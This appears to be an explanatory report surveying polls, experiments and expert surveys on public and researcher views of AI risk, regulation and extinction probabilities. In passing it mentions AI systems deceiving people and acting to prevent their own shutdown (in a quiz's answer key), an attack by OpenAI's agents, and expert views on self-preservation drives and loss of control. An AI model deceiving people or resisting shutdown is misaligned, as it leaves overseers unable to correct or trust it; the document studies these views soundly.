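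This also affects the argument over "preemption", a federal law that overrides state laws. The AI Policy Institute calls preemption the weakest proposal it tested, because only 16% would bar states from regulating. However, the 50% in the middle seem willing to let federal law replace state law once Congress has acted. They oppose removing state rules without replacing them, but may well trade them for strong national ones.

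People agree less about working with other countries. In the May Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. The AI Policy Institute asked specifically about shared safety standards, compared them with agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and gave arguments for and against. It found 55% in favour and 26% opposed. Among Republicans, 49% were in favour. So some Republicans may accept shared safety standards even though they dislike coordination in general.

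### What do people in other countries want?

People outside the United States also want safety rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from its online panels.

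Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in their purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), who wrote them (government authorities or technology firms) and where they applied (nationally or internationally). For example, a respondent might choose between a national safety rule written by firms and an international innovation rule written by governments. The researchers assigned these features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

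Safety mattered most. A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to win if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. Government's advantage over firms and international rules' advantage over national ones were each only about a quarter as large. Many pairs had the same purpose on both sides, which lowers the 12-point figure. When the purposes differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time. By the same calculation, government beat firms by only about 53% to 47%.

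| Country | Purpose | Author | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
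| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, in which they had to ignore a question about news sources and tick two particular answers. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers do not explain the preference for safety.

The preference for governments over firms is less secure. It was three to four points stronger when a set of questions came second or third in the survey than when the set came first, a difference as large as the average preference. People who had only just started thinking about the subject seem to have had almost no preference between the two.

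Results can also change with the trade-off a survey offers. Stanford HAI cites a survey by Ipsos and Google in which 58% of respondents worldwide thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% prioritized protecting industries through regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg set innovation against people's safety, not the protection of industries, so someone could easily choose safety in their survey and innovation in the other.

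### Why ask a government you don't trust?

One explanation is that people distrust AI companies even more than they distrust the government. Gallup reports that most Americans have little or no trust in how businesses use AI, and that this trust has declined.

But distrust of the government was more common than distrust of companies. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. According to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The two shares add up to 126%, so at least a quarter of adults must lack confidence in both.

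However, Pew asked about different kinds of trust: whether the government would be effective, and whether companies would be responsible. A weaker version of the explanation could therefore still be true. A voter might expect the government to regulate AI badly and still prefer that to leaving regulation to companies, which have a financial interest in the result.

Lundgren and Tallberg provide a better test, because they measured trust and preferences in the same people. Perceived danger predicted whether a person thought AI needed regulation, but trust in government and technology firms did not. On a seven-point scale of support for regulation, people who saw AI as a high risk scored about 0.6 points higher than people who saw it as a low risk, after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other differences. This suggests that people want rules mainly because they think AI is dangerous,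 whatever they think of the institutions involved.

People with more trust in their government had a stronger preference for government over firms to write the rules, and people with more trust in technology companies had a weaker one. Even that group still slightly preferred government. These comparisons were not planned in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

Republicans and Democrats in the US are an exception to this pattern. Republicans had more confidence than Democrats in the government's ability to regulate AI in 2025, but in the AI Policy Institute's survey a year later they were slightly less likely to want government-led standards (61% compared with 67%). The figures come from different polls, but if trust were the main reason for wanting the government in charge, Republicans should have been more likely than Democrats to want those standards.

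Some people may also distrust the government because they expect it to be too lenient. In a 2025 50-state survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, cited by Stanford HAI, 41% of respondents thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. About a third were not sure. For the 41%, low confidence in the government is a reason to demand stricter rules, and Stewart, the teacher in Utah, seems to think this way. People who trust neither side might prefer an outside body, which would fit with the 86% support for independent safety standards in a Quinnipiac University poll.

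## How firm are these opinions, and what changes them?

Americans lean towards caution about AI in nearly every poll, but the size of the majority depends a lot on how the pollster asks. Many respondents have never had to form a view on AI before being asked, and few think about it much between surveys. Reading one text or hearing one talk can shift some of their answers, although the experiments that show this measured the shift only immediately afterwards.

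### Answers that depend on the question

People often answer a question even when they have no opinion on the subject, especially if the pollster doesn't let them say they are unsure. In June 2026, 89% of adults in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, and 11% opposed it. A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute had asked likely voters about a formal review before release, and 65% supported it, with 19% opposed. The institute let people say they were not sure, while Verasight's two figures add up to 100%. Leaving out the unsure raises the institute's 65% to 77%, so the missing option accounts for about half of the gap. The rest must come from the wording and the samples.

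Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. It probably affected Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. At least a third must have supported both, which is reasonable if either policy would satisfy them. But among respondents who work on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported two opposite policies.

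The survey also tested what people know about AI, and high scorers seem more worried. Among them, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The test may exaggerate the link between knowledge and worry, because two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown, which anyone who already feared AI would easily get right. Low scorers were also less likely to call curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI (68%, compared with 91% of high scorers). Many of them may have no firm view either way.

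Organisations that want stricter AI policy pay for some of these polls. The results can still be accurate, but the sponsor chooses the questions. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a July 2023 survey that YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI. About three in four Democrats and Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten human existence. Three months earlier, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) had asked how likely AI was to cause extinction within a fixed time, rather than whether it could ever threaten humanity. Only 9% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

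Even the way a poll describes AI may affect the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University's pollsters described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities poll a few months later, 48% did. The two polls offered different answer options, so the phrase can't explain the whole difference, but people with settled opinions should not switch sides so easily.

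Better question wording can't fix how opt-in panels are recruited. A pollster can adjust such a sample to get the right mix of ages, incomes and past votes, but cannot easily correct for whatever made these people sign up for online surveys. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 research papers with public surveys on AI. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but they used the word inconsistently. Thirty-eight reported no feedback from participants on the design of the questions, so the researchers had little chance of learning that ordinary people see the subject differently.

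### Concern without much worry

Rethink Priorities' survey is still useful as history because it measured separately what people wanted, what they expected and how much they worried. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities questioned 2,444 American adults on Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies, and adjusted the answers to match the population. An open letter had called for a pause on some AI research a few weeks earlier, and 51% of respondents supported such a pause while 25% opposed it. In addition, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

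Yet 72% said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. When respondents had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. AI also ranked behind climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic.

That same spring, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" could refer to how likely the event is, how bad it would be or how anxious a person feels. Someone who has never felt anxious about AI could therefore truthfully say they are concerned. The question also doesn't measure salience, which is how much weight a person gives an issue without prompting.

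In Rethink Priorities' analysis, worry about AI was more closely linked to a general expectation that AI would do more harm than good than to a belief that it might wipe out humanity. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, and easier to do something about.

Later polls suggest that the fear has grown. According to Balara, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% of adults saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). But extinction ranked below every other danger in the report, including hacking (73%), job losses (65%) and people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%).

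The priority voters give AI has probably not risen as far. In The Argument's poll in early summer 2026, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but voters can predict this without caring about AI themselves.

### Are the young or the old more worried?

Two polls from 2026 found opposite age patterns in concern about AI. In the Associated Press and NORC poll from late September, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose steadily with age, from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those aged 65 and over.

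Chance can't explain the 32-point gap in concern between young and old voters in the institute's poll. The young group had only 215 people, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), but the margin of error for comparing two groups of about that size would be roughly 12 points. Young voters were also more often neutral or unsure (33% compared with 15%). Excluding these people, 61% of young voters and 86% of old voters were concerned, so most of the gap remains.

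Differences between the questions don't fully explain the conflicting results. Someone can find AI exciting and still think it is moving too fast, but polls with similar questions also produced different results for young adults. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults its usual question on concern and excitement, which is close to the institute's, in the same month and found that young adults were the more concerned group. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in May, much as the Associated Press and NORC did in September, and found young adults slightly less likely than others to call it too fast.

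The results make more sense when the polls are grouped by how they found respondents. Pew, NORC and Ipsos recruit their panels at random, and Fox News samples from a national list of voters. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute use opt-in panels.

| Poll in 2026 | Sample | What the figure counts | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP and NORC, in Pointer (September) | Random | AI is developing too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |
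| Pew Research Center (June) | Random | More concerned than excited | 55% (under 30) | 47% (50 to 64) |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH (October) | Random | AI is bad for society | 65% (under 30) | 53% (40 and over) |
| Fox News (May) | Random, voters | Regulating AI is urgent | 69% (under 30) | 84% (65 and over) |
| YouGov (May) | Opt-in | AI is moving too fast | 64% (under 30) | 71% (all adults) |
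| AI Policy Institute (June) | Opt-in, likely voters | More concerned than excited | 41% (18 to 34) | 73% (65 and over) |

Young people are more negative about AI itself in the random samples but less negative in the opt-in samples. This may be because young people who sign up for online surveys like technology more than others their age, but these polls can't confirm that. The institute polled only likely voters, but that is a weaker explanation, since Balara reports that voters under 30 in Fox News's random sample were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour a slower pace.

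Timing may also explain some of the difference, since YouGov asked before the July attack by OpenAI's agents and NORC asked after it. But Pew's survey also came before the attack, and it showed more concern among the young.

The age gap in random samples may not be large either. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 81% of millennials and 82% of baby boomers were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

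Older people probably were more concerned about AI than younger people a few years ago. OODA Loop's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports Pew figures showing that 61% of adults aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of those under 30. Young people have since grown more concerned, so the AI Policy Institute's result is closer to results from random samples in 2023 than to those from 2026.

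Older people were also more supportive of regulation in Verasight's survey. 63% of adults aged 65 and over strongly supported making companies publish safety tests, compared with 47% of those under 30.

### What happens when people read or hear a warning

Experiments that randomly assign what people read can show what changes their opinions, which polls taken at different times can't. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants from Prolific. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

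Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These shifts are modest, about the same as one reader in four moving up a single point.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether such warnings distract people from present harms, which would lower their ratings of those harms. In the first experiment, however, people who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The second experiment, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, came closest to supporting the distraction theory. The perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this result was borderline after correcting for the many hypotheses tested. When the third experiment repeated the measure with 4,800 Americans,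 perceived impact rose by 0.11 points, too small a change to distinguish from no change.

Critics of the media also suspect that humanlike language, such as "the model thinks", makes people overestimate AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans on Prolific. Most participants read seven or eight pages, written in either humanlike or neutral language, about chatbot-style language models or the systems that recommend films and products. The humanlike version told readers that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, and several other topics.

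The wording made little difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control and all three measures of responsibility, and were inconclusive on the other. But for language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. The study therefore doesn't rule out that describing chatbots as "wanting" things affects fear of a takeover, least of all after years of exposure.

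A further 97 of the 815 participants read articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI, and they did become more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. Some of that second change could come from the questions, because those on testing differed before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. Participants' views on loss of control showed no clear change, although the articles might have been expected to shift those views most.

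A live event seems to have moved some people further. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

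Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven broad ranges, so a few changed answers could push the median into the next one. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher estimate the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

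| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern fits the idea that people with less settled opinions change their minds more easily. The expert row is weak evidence, since only two experts changed their answer.

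This audience was not representative of the public. People who attend a talk with that title are already interested in the subject, and 93% of this audience agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The comparison included only about half of the roughly 180 people present. There was no control group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and some listeners may have felt they ought to report more fear after hearing him. The survey shows that an interested audience can change its views in an hour, but it can't show how the same talk would affect a random group of voters, or whether the changes lasted more than a few days.

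### Is doom a distraction, or a sales pitch?

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared this worry. One said that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. A House of Lords committee made a similar point to policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

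Some critics say the warnings serve AI companies. They argue that warning a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which could impress investors, and that a government focused on future AI may not regulate today's products. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites an argument that the focus on existential risk drives more investment into the digital economy at the expense of people in poorer countries. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and about a quarter of respondents in Politico's September poll saw AI leaders' warnings as marketing.

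*Big bang, low bar*, a response to the *Nature* editorial, accepts that catastrophe may be unlikely but argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Governments can prepare for such a disaster and still deal with smaller, more likely problems. But their time and money are limited, and the response leaves open how much of either should go to the less likely danger.

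Another reply addresses the accusation that AI companies spread the warning to sell their products. The companies did not invent it, since Yudkowsky was writing about unfriendly AI in 2001, long before chatbots were a commercial product. Academic scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside company heads. According to Pointer, OpenAI also cancelled the October 2026 release of its newest model over safety concerns and postponed its stock market listing, which would be a costly way to advertise. This evidence counters the claim that the companies are lying, but they could believe the warning and still profit from repeating it.

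The experiments can test how warnings affect the people who read them, and Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the charge that the warnings distract readers from other dangers, at least in the short run. The results are less informative about competition for attention in the press and in parliament, where space and time are limited, because participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them.

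The results are mixed on the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. Warnings did make AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe, as the charge implies, but the catastrophe articles in Hou and colleagues' study also made readers think worse of AI's effect on society, which makes them poor advertising to the public. Warnings might still work on investors, whom neither study set out to test, and a survey of readers can't show why a chief executive issued a warning.

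## Do AI experts share the public's fear?

Many AI experts share the fear of a takeover to some degree, but most are far more hopeful about AI than the public. In a December 2024 survey of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, about half put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 10% or more. In a Pew survey that year, over half of experts expected AI to be good for the United States, compared with about one in six members of the public.

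### Who counts as an expert?

Different groups of experts give different answers. A typical author at an AI conference knows how to build AI systems but may never have studied how people could lose control of them. Safety researchers have studied this, but many chose the work because they were already worried. Staff at the leading companies see new models before anyone else, but their employers profit from them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

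Nobody has a good record of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, not even forecasters with good records on other subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this includes AI experts, so it is hard to know whose probabilities to trust.

The result can depend heavily on who is asked. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50% among the audience at Kestin and Soares's Harvard event, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a very similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares suggest the gap may reflect the audience's existing interest in the subject, differences between the two questions, and the progress of AI in the meantime.

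### More hopeful, but still in favour of regulation

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compares the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 experts living in the United States. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences who confirmed that their work related to AI. Some of the conferences covered business, policy or ethics, so a person could qualify as an expert without having trained a model.

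| View in 2024 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
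| More worried that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | About 60% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

AI experts and the public disagree about whether AI will be good for the country but almost agree about regulation. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want the government to prevent the harm. Many experts also have a personal reason for optimism, because they earn their living from AI.

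Experts are more pessimistic than the public about truck driving, however. Among experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who fears for his job, is closer to the experts on this than to most Americans.

The experts also disagreed among themselves. 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Pew did not weight the expert sample, so the overall figure depends on who replied. If men and women had replied in equal numbers, it would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) also found in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 60% of university experts lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The two groups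 had similar views on the government's ability to regulate AI.

The specific dangers Pew asked both groups about were everyday ones such as impersonation, bias and misuse of data, so its results can't show whether experts fear a takeover less than the public does.

### Will AI destroy humanity within ten years?

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports a German survey that asked about a takeover more directly. The researchers surveyed 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts, 77 of whom were from Germany. Participants rated how likely various developments were within ten years on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", which the researchers converted to a scale from −100 to +100.

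| In ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −5.9 | +17.6 |
| destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 |
| supervises our private life | +61.1 | +55.6 |

A score of −76 means that most experts chose the lowest point on the scale or one near it. These scores are not probabilities, and someone who thought there was a 5% chance of disaster might well have chosen a point that low.

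The public rated every kind of machine takeover in the table as more likely than the experts did. But the experts rated job losses and surveillance as more likely than the public did, so they were not more optimistic about everything. Both groups thought humanity was more likely to lose control of AI than to be destroyed by it.

The exact gaps between experts and the public are uncertain. Each participant rated only 15 of the study's 71 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each one. Only 57 of the 119 people in the expert group described themselves as experts or recognised authorities in AI, while the rest said they were well informed or had basic knowledge.

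The public's answers also look less careful. Brauner and colleagues asked how positive or negative each development would be if it came true. For the destruction of humanity, experts gave an average of −80.8 and the public −43.4. Many members of the public probably chose answers near the middle of the scale without much thought, even though they had passed an attention check, because it is hard to believe that ordinary Germans are only half as opposed to the end of humanity as experts are. Choosing middle answers would also have raised the public's average for how likely the event was, so the real difference from experts may be smaller.

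### What conference authors estimate

The research organisation AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asking them for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. Of these, 1,321 answered a question on the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

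Headlines then said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the survey question also covered people surviving but permanently losing power, so the chance of extinction alone should be lower.

AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. It then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

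| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Respondents who gave at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, all wordings combined |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

Researchers' opinions probably changed only a little, since the mean rose by only about two points. The median doubled, but a small shift in answers can cause this because people tend to give such estimates in round numbers. If slightly fewer than half answer 10% or more, the median is likely to be 5%, and if slightly more than half do, it becomes 10%.

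Researchers' answers, like the public's, depend on how the question is worded. The 38% to 51% range in the table, from Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart's journal version of the 2023 results, reflects different ways of asking about the same danger.

The effect is even larger for dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Companies might take years to adopt the technology, and some jobs might remain human by choice, but these reasons don't seem enough to explain a 56-year gap. Many researchers probably had no settled forecast before AI Impacts asked for one.

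*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes another reason for caution, which is that forecasters tend to predict AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they make the prediction. The 2024 estimate of 18 years falls within that range, but the 2016 survey's estimate was 45 years, so AI Impacts' respondents have not always placed AGI the same number of years away.

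The low response rate could bias the results in either direction. Worried researchers may be more willing to answer questions about disaster, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that such surveys may attract people optimistic about what AI can achieve. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled. Katja Grace, who has led the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the method seem less credible than it is.

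Despite these problems, the results suggest that researchers are less likely than voters to expect a catastrophe. In the 2024 survey, 26% of researchers gave at least a 25% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, so at most 26% thought it more likely than not, and probably far fewer did. In The Argument's poll in early summer 2026, 27% of voters thought extinction alone was likely.

Researchers and the public rank their worries in much the same order. In a survey by AI Impacts, 83% of researchers thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In YouGov's survey of Americans, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 41% about a technology ending the human race. YouGov's figures include people who were only somewhat concerned,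 so the order is more comparable than the percentages.

Researchers, too, may not think first of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named it as their main concern when they answered in their own words. A researcher can put the chance of such a disaster at 10% and still name deepfakes as their main concern.

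The researchers in the AI Impacts survey also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But 72% favoured more research on AI safety.

### Why a small probability can justify great concern

A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 5% thinks it probably won't happen, but may still consider the risk one of the world's most important problems. One reason is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a family has a 1% chance of losing a $400,000 house to fire. The expected loss is $4,000, so insurance may be worth buying even though the house will probably never burn down.

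About 8 billion people are alive today. A 5% chance that all of them die has an expected loss of 400 million lives, the same as a disaster that is certain to kill 400 million people. At 0.1%, the expected loss is still 8 million lives.

Someone who accepts this calculation doesn't have to support every proposed safety measure, because a measure's value depends on how much it lowers the chance of extinction. A law that reduced that chance from 5% to 4% would save 80 million lives in expectation.

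The result is also no more reliable than the probability used to calculate it. When the possible loss is this large, even a made-up probability can produce an alarming number. If the real chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be eight lives. The AI Impacts figures also can't simply be multiplied by the world's population, because they include futures in which people are alive but powerless.

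### Are sceptics less familiar with the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at one large AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part.

Among those who answered, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They may think public debate exaggerates the danger but that somebody should still work on it.

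Field identified two broad views among experts. Some see future AI as a tool that people can control, while others expect it to act more like an agent with drives of its own. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
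| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups gave similar answers on whether an advanced AI would try to preserve itself, but they disagreed much more on whether people could switch it off anyway. This suggests that the main dispute is about how well people could control such an AI, and less about what it would try to do. The averages for safety researchers come from about ten people at most, so another sample could easily give different results.

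Many of the experts did not know basic ideas from safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Experts who knew less about the idea were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans, thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

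Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they have not read the research, rather than because they considered its claims and rejected them. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers and learn the vocabulary, so their worry could explain their knowledge instead. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, and they would be both worried and well informed. Field acknowledges that experts interested in safety may have been more willing to respond.

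The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

Field's survey included a small experiment that could have supported the explanation that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. If the explanation were right, the warnings should have made people more worried. Responses shifted slightly in that direction, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, and each read just one short text, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

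### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks for probabilities from both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on other questions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

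An event of that size would be far smaller than a takeover. A software fault that crashed one passenger plane could meet the threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier tournament run by the institute produced an estimate of about 3% for extinction from AI this century. A forecaster could reasonably give both answers, because an AI accident that kills 50 people is far more likely than one that kills everybody.

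The institute has also surveyed the public, and Portfolio reports that they expected less AI progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI could assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. Higher expectations of what AI will be able to do therefore can't easily explain the public's greater fear.

A panel of 272 experts gave much more alarming answers about the near future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers. In late 2025, the panel judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things went on as usual.

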